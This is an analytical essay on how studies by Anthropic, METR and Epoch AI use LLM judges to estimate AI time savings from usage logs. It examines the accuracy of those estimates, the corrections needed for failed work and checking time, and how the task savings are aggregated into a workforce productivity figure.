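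The threshold also makes the result sensitive to the scale of the judges' estimates. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times are half the judges' estimates, the 8.2% are days of work that would take at least 12 hours without AI, which a determined engineer could sometimes manage. A constant exaggeration would not explain the rise since 2025, but the exaggeration may have grown if agents now write longer code for the same job. The judges have to estimate the time for exactly the change that OpenAI merged, so if an agent adds 400 lines of tests where an engineer would have written 100, the estimate includes the time to write all 400.

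Dividing the hours evenly between days introduces another error. An engineer might do nearly all of a 36-hour change on one of the three days with commits, but Epoch AI would record three 12-hour days. Or an engineer might combine three days of commits into one before submitting the change, and Epoch AI would record all 36 hours on a single day. Epoch AI had nothing to check its daily totals against. When Deng compared one METR staff member's committed code with the judge's daily estimates, the number of lines explained only about 46% of the variation in the estimates, partly because people don't always commit code on the day they write it.

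Finally, Epoch AI's totals credit the contributor with the work in a merged change but leave out any time colleagues spent reviewing it. That review time may be growing. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that in a sample of 718 firms, reviews took longer after the firms adopted coding agents, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

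## How accurate a model's time estimates are

All log-based estimates depend on an LLM judge's estimate of how long the work would take without AI. That estimate is *stable* if it stays about the same when someone rewords the question. The judge gets the *ordering* right if it gives longer estimates to tasks that take people longer, and the *scale* right if the number of hours is correct. A judge that always answered "two hours" would be perfectly stable, but it would give the same estimate for fixing a typo as for a month-long project. If a judge doubled every duration, it would order tasks perfectly, but every time savings factor would be twice as large as it should be.

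Most published tests report correlations, which mainly measure ordering. For a *rank correlation*, researchers sort the tasks by estimated time and again by actual time, then compare each task's position in the two lists. The result is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. A *log correlation* also reflects how far apart the durations are. It measures how closely the tasks follow a straight line when the logarithm of estimated time is plotted against the logarithm of actual time. On this plot, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from 10 hours to 20, so a few huge tasks don't dominate the result.

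Both correlations can be perfect when the hours are badly wrong. Here are two invented judges:

| True time | Judge that doubles | Judge that compresses |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 16 hours | 32 hours | 8 hours |

A model that doubles every true time and a model that compresses the differences between true times both have a rank correlation of 1 and a log correlation of 1. On a plot of log estimates against log true times, doubling adds log 2 to every log estimate, which moves the line up but leaves it straight. The compressing model turns every fourfold difference in true time into a twofold difference in the estimate, so its line is flatter but still straight.

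To detect these errors, researchers have to look at where the line is and how steep it is. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, a benchmark of how well AI agents predict and control their own running time, fit this equation:

log(estimate) = α + β × log(actual time)

β, the compression exponent, is 1 for the judge that doubles and 0.5 for the judge that compresses. An exponent of 1 doesn't rule out a scale error, because doubling changes only α.

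### Rewording the question

To test stability, Claude estimated task times under each of Anthropic's alternative descriptions of the worker, using 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The log correlations between the versions were 0.89 to 0.93, so the wording has little effect on which tasks get longer estimates. But correlations don't measure whether one wording produced much longer estimates overall than another.

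Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured how much a prompt's wording changes time estimates in 4,100 sessions with two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the average estimate by about 3%. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed it by 11% for Fable and 7% for Sol. The models were forecasting from a task description rather than judging a transcript, but if the result also holds for transcripts, wording is a minor source of error.

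Stable time estimates can still be wrong. When asked how long a skilled professional would need to reimplement LuaJIT, existing software for running programs, Fable estimated 240,000 minutes and Sol 250,000, or about 4,000 hours (two working years). The estimates differ by only 4%, but nobody timed a professional doing the work. When asked about human professionals, the models occasionally named the person who originally did the work, so they may sometimes be recalling a project's history instead of estimating how long it would take to build again.

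### Telling long tasks from short ones

Anthropic tested a model's time estimates against actual working times, using 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects. Each ticket described a piece of work in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, and included the developers' own time estimate and the time they eventually recorded.

| Source of the estimate | Rank correlation with recorded time | Log correlation with recorded time |
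|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic's description of Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' is fair for the rank correlation but understates the gap in the log correlation. Squaring a log correlation gives the share of the variation in (log) working time that the estimates account for, which is 45% for the developers and 21% for Claude. The developers had the advantage of knowing the code and having seen how long similar tickets took. Some may also have recorded a time close to their estimate because they had planned the work to fit it.

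Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, the same compression shown in the table of invented judges. Anthropic concludes that the real differences between tasks may be larger than the ones it reports. Some compression is unavoidable when a forecaster has little information, because the sensible guess for a vague ticket is close to the typical duration. Suppose a forecaster made the best use of its information, but its estimates had a log correlation of only 0.46 with the true durations. For tasks whose true durations differed by a factor of 100, its estimates would differ by a factor of about 2.6 on average.

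In the ticket test, Claude saw only each ticket's title and description, whereas the main study's judge read a whole conversation, including the finished answer. The study's prompts also asked for reasoning before the estimate, which Anthropic later found to improve time estimates substantially, but the ticket prompt asked for a number without explanation. These differences suggest the judge might do better on chats than on tickets. However, the tickets cover only software, and there is no comparable test for lesson plans, contracts or menus. In its January edition, Anthropic says it tested its measures mainly for "directional accuracy" and that none should be treated as exact.

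Other tests suggest that models can tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Johnston and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5 mini, on 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate completion times for tasks in two benchmarks. The models got the general order right on Cybench, a set of security challenges. The other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of real software issues that people had sorted into four duration ranges, and the models' estimates were too close together to separate the longer ranges well.

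These correlations aren't directly comparable, because tasks are easier to rank by length when their lengths vary widely. The same judge can have a high correlation on a sample that runs from five-minute fixes to week-long projects and a low one on a sample in which everything takes about two hours.

### Getting the number of hours right

METR's test gives the most direct evidence on whether a model's time estimates for coding transcripts are the right size. Four METR staff estimated how long the work in 26 of their own transcripts would have taken without AI, and one did the same for eight more using only the resulting pull requests and issues. The model's estimates had a log correlation of 0.83 with these 34 human estimates. They were typically within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human estimates, though occasionally further off, and most were higher.

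METR compares the 0.83 with the developers' 0.67 on Anthropic's tickets, but the 0.67 was calculated from estimates and recorded working time, and the 0.83 from two sets of estimates. METR's staff had done the work with an agent, so they never found out how long it would have taken by hand. If an engineer working alone would have lost an afternoon to an obscure bug, both the staff member and the judge could easily have left that time out of their estimates.

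The judge's estimates might be too high partly because it counts some failed work as successful. Deng adds that agents break work into small steps a person would skip, and the judge may count some of those steps. For a few days, Deng also asked several staff how many times faster Claude Code had made their work that day. Every answer was lower than the best estimate from the transcripts, and most were below its 90% interval. This fits with the judge overestimating, although people also estimate their own speedup poorly.

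But the staff's estimates may have been too low. According to Shape of Code's *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026), a blog post that is sceptical of using models for this purpose, about two thirds of human estimates for software tasks of a few hours are within a factor of two of the truth, and 95% are within a factor of four. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), which describes METR's first trial, reports a correlation of 0.59 between developers' forecasts and the time they actually took on issues they did without AI. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a finance professional's estimates averaged 12.5 hours per task, but the analysts who did the tasks took more than 18 hours on average. (Some of that extra time came from the benchmark's own requirements.)

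If METR's staff made a similar error, their estimates would be about 31% too low. A judge that gave twice their figure would be giving only about 1.4 times the true time. So METR's test suggests the judge overestimates, but it can't show by how much.

Two of the other tests do use timed human work. Johnston and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini generally predicted longer times than the Codeforces solvers took, and Liu and colleagues found that both of their models consistently overestimated times on Cybench. But the Codeforces times come from the five fastest people, and the Cybench times from the first people to solve each challenge, so an estimate that is right for a competent professional should be too high for them.

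Epoch AI had no human times to check its estimates against, but it could compare the estimates of three judges. Their log correlations with each other were 0.95 to 0.98, so the judges ranked the pull requests by size in nearly the same order. On the median pull request, however, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so at least one judge must be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 or more, whatever the true time is. Epoch AI used the middle estimate, which protects against one outlying judge but not against an error that all three share.

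Giving the judges more reasoning and context made little difference to their estimates. When Epoch AI turned on extended thinking for 20 pull requests, the median estimate changed by only 10.1%, though the original prompt had already asked the judges to reason through the steps before answering. When the judges could also read files and the whole code change, the median further change was zero. This is more evidence that the estimates are stable, and it suggests that any scale error doesn't come from hasty reading. Epoch AI also warns that METR's validation doesn't directly apply to its own numbers, because its judges read code changes rather than transcripts.

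Random errors can also make a total too high. Suppose two tasks would each take four hours, and the judge estimates two hours for one and eight for the other. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions, but they add up to 10 hours instead of 8. This affects METR's and Epoch AI's totals more than Anthropic's medians.

### The untested half of the ratio

All of these tests concern time without AI. Anthropic also used a judge to estimate the time with AI, but its published validation doesn't compare those estimates with measured times. The judge estimates the two durations from different evidence, so there is no particular reason to expect it to overestimate both by the same factor, which would leave the percentage of time saved correct.

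Research on how well models estimate their own running time gives some idea of the difficulty. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that the median advance estimates from leading models were 4 to 6 times too long. The models predicted tens of seconds or even minutes for tasks they finished in under ten seconds. Models could be better at the different problem of estimating a person's time, since people write far more about how long their own work takes.

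Estimates made after a task depend heavily on timestamps. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long they had taken on 23 finished tasks. With the session log, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and the errors of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reached about 2.6. Much of the error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. Without those, all three agents' typical errors were between factors of 1.4 and 2. Anthropic's prompt lists message length, reading speed and similar clues for the judge to use, but doesn't mention timestamps. METR avoided most of this problem by using the timestamps of messages that people typed.

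### What a scale error does to the result

A judge that doubles the time without AI turns a true factor of 2.5 into 5, and a true saving of 60% into 80%.

The error also affects a total for the economy. Anthropic multiplies the natural logarithm of each task's factor by the task's weight, then adds up the results. Correcting a factor from 5 to 2.5 lowers its logarithm from 1.61 to 0.92, which cuts the task's contribution by 43%. The table shows the corrected results for different errors, starting from an estimated factor of 5 and assuming that the time with AI is right.

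| Judge's estimate of time without AI | Corrected factor | Corrected saving | Change in contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true time | 10 | 90% | +43% |
| Correct | 5 | 80% | none |
| 1.5 times the true time | 3.3 | 70% | −25% |
| Twice the true time | 2.5 | 60% | −43% |
| 3 times the true time | 1.7 | 40% | −68% |

Correcting a doubled estimate halves every factor, which subtracts 0.69 from its natural logarithm. This matters most for tasks with small savings. A factor of 20 would fall to 10, and the task would lose only 23% of its contribution. For the hardware issues in Anthropic's study, the saving would fall from 56% to 12%. Checking diagnostic images, which had an estimated saving of 20%, would take 60% longer with AI than without it.

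Compression also distorts comparisons between tasks. If the judge overestimates how long short tasks take and underestimates long ones, AI will seem to help more with short tasks than it does, and less with long ones. An error preserves the ranking of tasks by time saved only if it is the same for every task.

Deng thinks METR's estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a time-savings factor of 1 from one of 10 or 100, but are otherwise only approximate. That seems about right, given an error of a factor of 2 to 3. A measured factor of 5 is decent evidence that AI saved time on the task, but poor evidence that the factor is 5 rather than 2.5.

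Anthropic suggests using the estimates to compare tasks or track changes over time. A scale error matters less for these purposes, but only if it is constant. The differences between Epoch AI's three judges show that replacing one model with another could change the estimated hours considerably even if people's work stayed the same. Researchers who upgrade their judge should therefore also run the new one on some of the old logs.

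### Testing the judge against a clock

A better test would time people doing tasks from the logs without AI. Anthropic could start with conversations that users have agreed to share, as it did for the wording test. It would need to sample tasks of different lengths from different occupations, and find people who, like the worker described in the prompt, have the right skills and all the relevant background. The judge would then estimate each task's time from the original transcript, using the same prompt as the main study. Anthropic could report the typical ratio of estimated to actual time separately for short and long tasks, to reveal scale errors and compression that may not show up in a correlation.

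Paying people to do a sample of chat tasks without AI would be affordable. If 100 tasks averaged 1.4 hours and three people did each one, the work would take 420 hours. That would cost $21,000 at the $50 an hour METR offered in its second trial, or $63,000 at the $150 it had paid before, although lawyers and managers would cost more. Tasks from coding agents would be much more expensive, because some would take days by the judge's estimate. Developers' reluctance to work without AI would also make volunteers harder to find, and those who agreed might not be typical.

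Timing people can also give the wrong answer. METR has timed human work for many of the tasks in its AI benchmarks. It says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that these times probably overstate what an expert would need, because the people it timed had much less context than someone doing similar work in their own job. METR also uses only the times of successful attempts, which could make difficult tasks look shorter if slower people tend to give up.

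An easier first step would be to use the 110 issues that developers completed without AI in METR's first trial. These were real tasks in projects the developers knew, and a judge could read the finished code and estimate how long each one took. This would directly test the scale of estimates from a method like Epoch AI's, but only for software, and only for the issues people were working on in early 2025. Deng has proposed comparing the time savings factor from transcripts with the speedup from a randomised trial. This broader check would test both halves of the ratio at once, but a mismatch wouldn't show which half was wrong.

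## Failed work, checking time and quality

Even if a judge got both durations right, the estimated time saving would be too large for any task where the AI's answer was wrong. The estimated time without AI is for a finished task, so the comparison is fair only if the task was also finished with AI. Somebody has to notice the error and then fix it or start again, usually after the chat log ends. That might be the user an hour later, a colleague reviewing the work, or whoever maintains it the following year.

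### A correction for failure and checking

Suppose a person tries a task with AI, which succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person notices and does the whole task by hand. They spend the time with AI in either case, and the time without AI only after a failure:

expected time = time with AI + (1 − p) × time without AI

Dividing this by the time without AI and subtracting the result from 1 gives the expected saving:

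expected saving = p − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

Suppose a task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, an apparent saving of 80%. If the AI succeeds 70% of the time and the worker redoes failed tasks without it, the expected time is 18 + 0.3 × 90 = 45 minutes. The saving falls to 50%, and the time savings factor falls from 5 to 2.

Checking adds to the time with AI whether or not the answer is right. Twenty minutes of checking would raise the expected time to 65 minutes and reduce the saving to 28% and the factor to 1.4.

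| Success rate | Saving with no checking | Saving with 20 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 58% |
| 90% | 70% | 48% |
| 70% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 8% |
| 30% | 10% | −12% |

AI saves time on average only if p is larger than the ratio of the two times. In this example, the break-even success rate is 20% without checking and 42% with it. So an unreliable AI can still be worth trying on work that is quick to hand over and quick to check.

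The formula also means that the saving can't exceed p, however fast the AI is. At a success rate of 70%, even an instant answer that needed no checking would give a factor of only 3.3. Log-based factors of 10 or 20 therefore require the AI to be right nearly every time, or failures to be quick to repair.

Failures are often fairly quick to repair, because a wrong answer usually contains something usable. If a repair takes 30 minutes instead of the full 90, the expected time with checking is 47 minutes and the saving is 48%. But the formula assumes that the person always spots a failure, and working from a misleading answer can take longer than starting from scratch.

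METR gives failed work zero hours but still counts the user's minutes, which leads to a different result. For ten of the tasks above, with no checking, the user would spend 180 minutes and get seven successes worth 630 minutes, a factor of 3.5. The formula gives 2 because it also counts the 270 minutes needed to do the other three tasks by hand. METR's transcripts don't contain work done by hand, so its factor covers only the time people spent with the agent.

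### How researchers decide whether the work succeeded

Logs don't include a success rate, so researchers have to infer one. METR's judge relies on signs in the transcript, such as whether the user complains, and Epoch AI relies on whether OpenAI merged the code. A sample of merged changes excludes abandoned attempts, so researchers can't use it to measure how often the AI failed or how many hours people lost when it did.

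For its January edition, Anthropic had Claude rate whether Claude had completed each task successfully. This method works on any conversation, even when the user never reacts to the answer. But Claude may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. If it gives a wrong answer about tax law because it lacks the relevant information, another copy of Claude may well accept that answer.

Anthropic compared versions of this measure with a human researcher's ratings, using a small set of chats whose users had sent feedback. Ratings from a simple question about success matched the researcher's better than ratings from a more detailed question. But the researcher also saw only the conversation, and people who send feedback may not be typical users.

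Code that passes automated tests is often unusable, even though the tests seem like a more objective sign of success. METR (2025) gave real software issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's code changes by hand and found none that a project could merge as it was. In METR's later study, maintainers turned down about half of the test-passing code, often for reasons other than style. According to The Decoder, many of the rejected changes had functional errors and didn't fix the underlying problem.

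Those rejections don't translate directly into a value of p. METR points out that the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their code after feedback, as a human developer would. A user who replies "this breaks the login page" may get a working version two minutes later. The number of minutes of work each change needed to become acceptable would be more useful for estimating time saved. METR estimated this for its 15 changes, but it didn't time anyone making the repairs.

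### Anthropic's adjusted growth figure

Claude rated 67% of the conversations in Anthropic's chat product as successful, including 78% of those seeking help with everyday life and 61% of those about software development. In the sample from the developer interface, the rate was only 49%. Anthropic suggests this may be because each record there is a single exchange, so nobody can clarify the request or correct the answer.

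These rates greatly reduce the January edition's estimated savings. In chats, the average time with AI was about 8% of the average time without it. Under the redo-by-hand formula, the saving is 67% − 8% = 59% instead of 92%, and the factor is 2.4 instead of 12. For the developer interface, the saving is 44% and the factor falls from about 20 to 1.8. These figures are rough because they combine averages and assume that failed tasks are as long as successful ones. They also leave out time spent checking.

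Anthropic used the success rates to revise its estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of US labour productivity. The adjusted figure is 1.2 points based on chats and 1.0 based on the developer interface. (Both samples gave 1.8 before the adjustment.)

Anthropic multiplied the logarithm of each task's time savings factor by the task's success rate, which lowers the estimate less than the redo-by-hand formula does. In the illustrative example, the logarithm of 5 is 1.61, and 70% of that is 1.13, which corresponds to a factor of 3.1 and a saving of 68%. The redo-by-hand formula gave a factor of 2 and a saving of 50%.

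Anthropic justifies this by saying that a task may consist of smaller parts, and that workers would use AI only for the parts where it is effective. That seems too generous, because people often learn what AI can't do by trying it, and the attempt takes time. Anthropic also presents the adjustment as a response to the criticism that workers have to validate AI output. But multiplying by a success rate doesn't account for validation, because people have to check the correct answers too.

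Suppose every task had a factor of 5 and a success rate of 67%. Anthropic's method would reduce 1.8 points to 1.2, while the redo-by-hand formula would reduce them to about 0.7. If people also spent 20 minutes checking each 90-minute task, the second figure would fall to about 0.3. Real tasks vary too much for these to be serious estimates of growth, but the comparison suggests that how failed work is treated matters about as much as a judge that doubles every duration.

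The success rate also depends on who is using the AI. Anthropic found in its March edition that more experienced users were more likely to get a successful response, even though they attempted higher-value tasks. If many beginners joined, the average success rate could therefore fall even if the model stayed the same.

### Success on longer tasks

If AI fails more often on long tasks, a success rate calculated per conversation will exaggerate how much work gets done. Suppose AI succeeds at nine half-hour tasks and fails at one ten-hour task. It has succeeded at 90% of the tasks, but those tasks make up only 31% of the hours of work.

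In the developer interface sample, success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. Anthropic's fitted line passes 50% at 3.5 hours. Success in chats declined much more slowly, and a straight-line extrapolation would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. Anthropic thinks this may be because people break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way. In that case, some of the higher success rate comes from the user's own work, which should count toward the time with AI.

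People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, the observed success rates will be higher than Claude could achieve on all the tasks in their jobs. This is fine for estimating the time saved on the tasks they bring, but a problem when researchers apply the same saving to an entire O\*NET entry.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found a gentle decline, using human ratings rather than a model's opinion of its own work. It collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI output from people with experience in the relevant job. The tasks came from O\*NET entries, and GPT-4 first screened out tasks where a language model would save less than 10% of the time. Raters said how long each task takes a person and scored the output from 1 to 9, as a manager would see it. A score of 7 means the output is just good enough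 to use without edits, 8 means it is average, and 9 means it is superior.

On average, 60% of the outputs scored at least 7. The success rate fell by about 7.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length, so the fitted curve drops from roughly 63% for a one-hour task to 56% for an eight-hour one. In most job families, Mertens and colleagues couldn't distinguish this decline from zero. Success varied more by kind of work, from an average of 47% for legal tasks to 73% for installation, maintenance and repair (counting only tasks that are at least partly text).

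The average of 60% is too low for current models because the sample of over 40 models includes old and small ones such as GPT-3.5. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the success rate of the frontier models of the time on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

On their scale, a score of 6 means the output needs minor edits, while a score of 1 means someone has to start over. Both count as failures in a single success rate, but the first might take five minutes to fix and the second the whole 90. If a study recorded how long raters took to bring each output up to standard, the formula could use that measured time instead of the worst-case assumption.

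### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports success rates for work that the company's own researchers hand to coding agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on work that is hard to verify, this exclusion makes the success rate too high.

A follow-up in November estimated how often the agents succeed without human intervention. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks judged to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

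Using 46% as p in the formula would be a mistake, because the other 54% includes tasks that succeeded after some help. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. Suppose a three-hour task takes ten minutes to hand over. If the researcher redoes every task in the 54% by hand, the expected saving is 40%. But if 30% of all tasks succeed after half an hour of extra steering, and the researcher redoes only the remaining 24%, the expected time is 10 + 9 + 43 = 62 minutes and the saving is about 65%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often researchers intervene and for how long. In this example, only the 46% comes from OpenAI, and the other inputs are hypothetical.

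The doubling since March may also overstate how much the agents improved. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, as EconoTimes reports. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. If researchers gave agents equal amounts of these two kinds of work, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to four fifths of the total, the rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. The doubling could also understate the improvement, since researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder problems.

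An agent can complete a task and still produce poor work. OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent might run exactly the experiment a researcher asked for but write it up so confusingly that the reader needs an hour to understand it, and a classifier could reasonably count that as a success.

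In research, nobody may know for some time whether an answer is right. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. These reviewers had already worked on the same questions, an advantage that someone using an agent for new research doesn't have. Two papers are far too few to give a success rate.

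### Costs for reviewers and maintainers

A log of one user's time leaves out the time other people spend checking the work. If a colleague needs an extra 15 minutes to review the output in the illustrative example, the expected time rises from 65 minutes to 80, and the saving falls from 28% to 11%. Only the extra time should count, because colleagues also review work done by hand. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents, which suggests that AI use adds some review time.

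Some errors go unnoticed at first. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument, and it revised 14 others. A judge reading the original sessions on 6 October could easily have counted all three as successes. Mathematicians can verify part of this work with little effort because many of the results came with formal versions that a computer can check, but most lesson plans, contracts and software have no equivalent.

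Rare errors can matter if they take a long time to fix. Suppose 5% of outputs contain a mistake that nobody notices at the time, and each mistake later takes ten hours to sort out. That adds an average of 30 minutes per task. In the example with 20 minutes of checking, the expected time would rise from 65 minutes to 95, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

People also make serious mistakes without AI, so the relevant figure is how many more or fewer they make with it. Measuring this would require following both kinds of work for months after completion, which none of the log studies does.

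### When the AI's work is better

The corrections so far all compare the AI with a professional who never fails. This is unfair to the AI. Suppose the person in the example also gets the task right only 70% of the time, and redoes it until it is right. Working alone, they would need 90 ÷ 0.7 = 129 minutes on average. Starting with AI, they would need 38 minutes for the attempt and the checking, plus a 30% chance of having to spend those 129 minutes, or about 77 minutes in total. The saving is 40% rather than 28%. (This assumes the person spots their own failures without any extra checking, so the true saving could be larger.)

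AI can also produce better work than the person would have done. Mertens and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that raters judged roughly 28% of outputs to be of superior quality on one-hour tasks and 24% on eight-hour tasks.

A time ratio misses some improvements in quality. If Claude points out a serious risk in a contract that an analyst would have overlooked, the benefit could be far greater than the hour saved on reading. A programmer might also use the time an agent frees up to test a change more carefully. The ratio would miss the benefit of that testing, and the saving measured from the log might even be smaller because the testing takes time.

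The ratio can also be too high when Claude produces more than the user wanted, because the judge counts the time needed for all of it. To value a difference in quality, researchers would need to know what the person would have produced without AI and how long it would have taken. They could record how many hours people with and without AI take to produce acceptable work, then ask experienced raters to compare the finished work without knowing which was made with AI.

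## Adding task savings up to a workforce figure

Anthropic weighted the time savings from its chat logs and added them up to estimate a labour productivity gain of 1.8% a year for ten years across the US workforce.

### Weighting each task

The time shares come from Claude's guesses at weekly hours. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the hours didn't need to add up to 40, because the researchers would rescale them afterwards. For programmers, Claude's answers came to 23% of working time for writing and maintaining code, 15% for analysing and rewriting programs, and smaller shares for testing, documentation and meetings. The researchers call these shares only approximate and report no test of them.

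Each task's share of working time matters because a few tasks can fill most of a job. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic found that only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appeared in Claude chats, but one of them was their most time-consuming task, reading and entering data from source documents. Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of their time. Counting tasks equally would therefore make microbiologists look more affected by AI than data entry workers, but weighting tasks by hours reverses the order.

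Tasks that didn't appear in the sample got a gain of zero, as if AI made no difference to them. For the rest, Anthropic multiplied the logarithm of the time savings factor by the task's share of the occupation's time and the occupation's share of US wages:

total gain in logs = sum of (share of wages × share of time × ln(time savings factor))

Suppose an occupation earns 1% of all US wages, and its workers spend a fifth of their time on a task with a factor of 5. The task contributes 0.01 × 0.2 × ln 5 ≈ 0.0032, or about 0.3% of national labour productivity. Weighting by wages makes an hour of a manager's time count for more than an hour of a cook's, which assumes that pay reflects what the hour produces.

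Finally, Anthropic spread the total over ten years, assuming that by then everyone in the US economy uses Claude or something similar for all the tasks in the sample. The logs provide no evidence for the ten-year figure. The same total would be 3.6% a year if adoption took five years and 0.9% if it took twenty. The gain is also one-off, so the extra growth stops once everybody has adopted the AI, unless the AI improves.

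### The result, and how to rebuild it

US labour productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019 and by 2.1% a year since 1947, so another 1.8 percentage points a year would roughly double the growth rate. Software developers account for 19% of Anthropic's estimated gain, general and operations managers for about 6%, market research analysts and marketing specialists for 5%, customer service representatives for 4% and secondary school teachers for 3%. Restaurants, construction, retail and healthcare delivery contribute little, mostly because few of their tasks appeared in the chats.

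The study also gives a gain of 1.1% a year in *total factor productivity*, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital combined. This is the 1.8% multiplied by labour's share of income, 0.6, which gives 1.08%. (In plain-text copies of Anthropic's web page the share looks like 0.64, but the 4 is a footnote number.) The other 0.7 points of labour productivity growth depend on the assumption that businesses respond to more productive workers by buying more equipment, buildings and software. If they didn't, output per worker would grow by only about 1.1% a year.

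METR's note on task mix reduces the whole calculation to two numbers. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. The total is then:

0.11 × ln 5 = 0.11 × 1.61 = 0.177

METR describes this as a productivity increase of roughly 17%, but 0.177 is a logarithm. Converting it back gives e^0.177 = 1.19, a gain of 19%. Spread over ten years, that is 1.8% a year, which matches the published result.

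*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), an earlier draft by an economist at METR, put the share of tasks at 25% instead of 11%. Anthropic doesn't state the share in its text, but it can be calculated from the result. To get 1.8% a year from savings of 80%, the share has to be about 11%. With 25%, the total would be 0.25 × 1.61 = 0.40, or a gain of 50% over ten years and about 4.1% a year.

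The discrepancy is easy to miss because Cunningham also used a different formula that happens to give a similar number. It multiplies the 25% share by the 80% saving to get a total time saving of 20%, which is close to the 19% gain in output from the smaller share.

### The same method with smaller inputs

The approach comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first released as a working paper in 2024) uses the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks to estimate the gain in GDP. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI raises GDP by 1.6% by 2030, and says this is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. Anthropic's 19% is more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

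Since the method is essentially the same, the gap must come mainly from the inputs. A 27% saving on 5% of all work, for example, would give a total of 1.6%. Anthropic's share of work is about twice that, and the logarithm of its speedup factor is about five times as large. Its total therefore depends heavily on whether the 80% saving holds for all the work in the same O\*NET entries. If the saving on the 11% were 26%, which is one of the trial results Anthropic cites, the total gain would be only 3.4%.

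The 11% is uncertain too, because it depends on how often a task has to appear in the chats before it counts. For the January edition, Anthropic repeated the calculation on a million conversations. It got 1.8 percentage points a year when it counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, and roughly 5 points when it lowered the threshold to 15, simply because many more tasks were then assigned a saving instead of zero.

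Anthropic says it chose the cutoff of 200 because that value reproduced the earlier result. That choice makes the two studies consistent, so the second 1.8 doesn't confirm the first. The developer interface sample also gave 1.8, which is slightly better evidence, although Anthropic attributes the match to two differences that happened to cancel out. That sample covered a narrower set of tasks, but its time savings factors were higher.

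Neither cutoff is clearly better. If people bring a task to Claude 15 times in a million chats, the lower cutoff applies the full saving to every hour spent on that task nationwide. The higher cutoff counts no saving, even if AI would be useful for half of those hours. A better calculation would use the fraction of each task's hours in which AI could help, but this would require data on how people spend their working time as well as on what they ask Claude.

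### Hulten's theorem

Anthropic adds up the task savings using *Hulten's theorem*, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, when one part of an efficient, competitive economy becomes slightly more productive, the percentage gain for the whole economy is that part's percentage improvement multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP. A 1% improvement in an industry whose sales equal 4% of GDP raises total productivity by 0.04%. For work that people do, Anthropic weights each task by its share of all wages multiplied by labour's share of income. It then divides the result by labour's share to convert the gain in total factor productivity into a gain in labour productivity.

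The theorem is useful because people can apply it without knowing how the parts of the economy fit together. In an efficient economy, people have already divided their time so that one more minute is worth about the same in every activity. If a task becomes 1% faster, nearly all the gain comes from the time saved on work they were already doing, because moving a few minutes to or from the task would add almost nothing.

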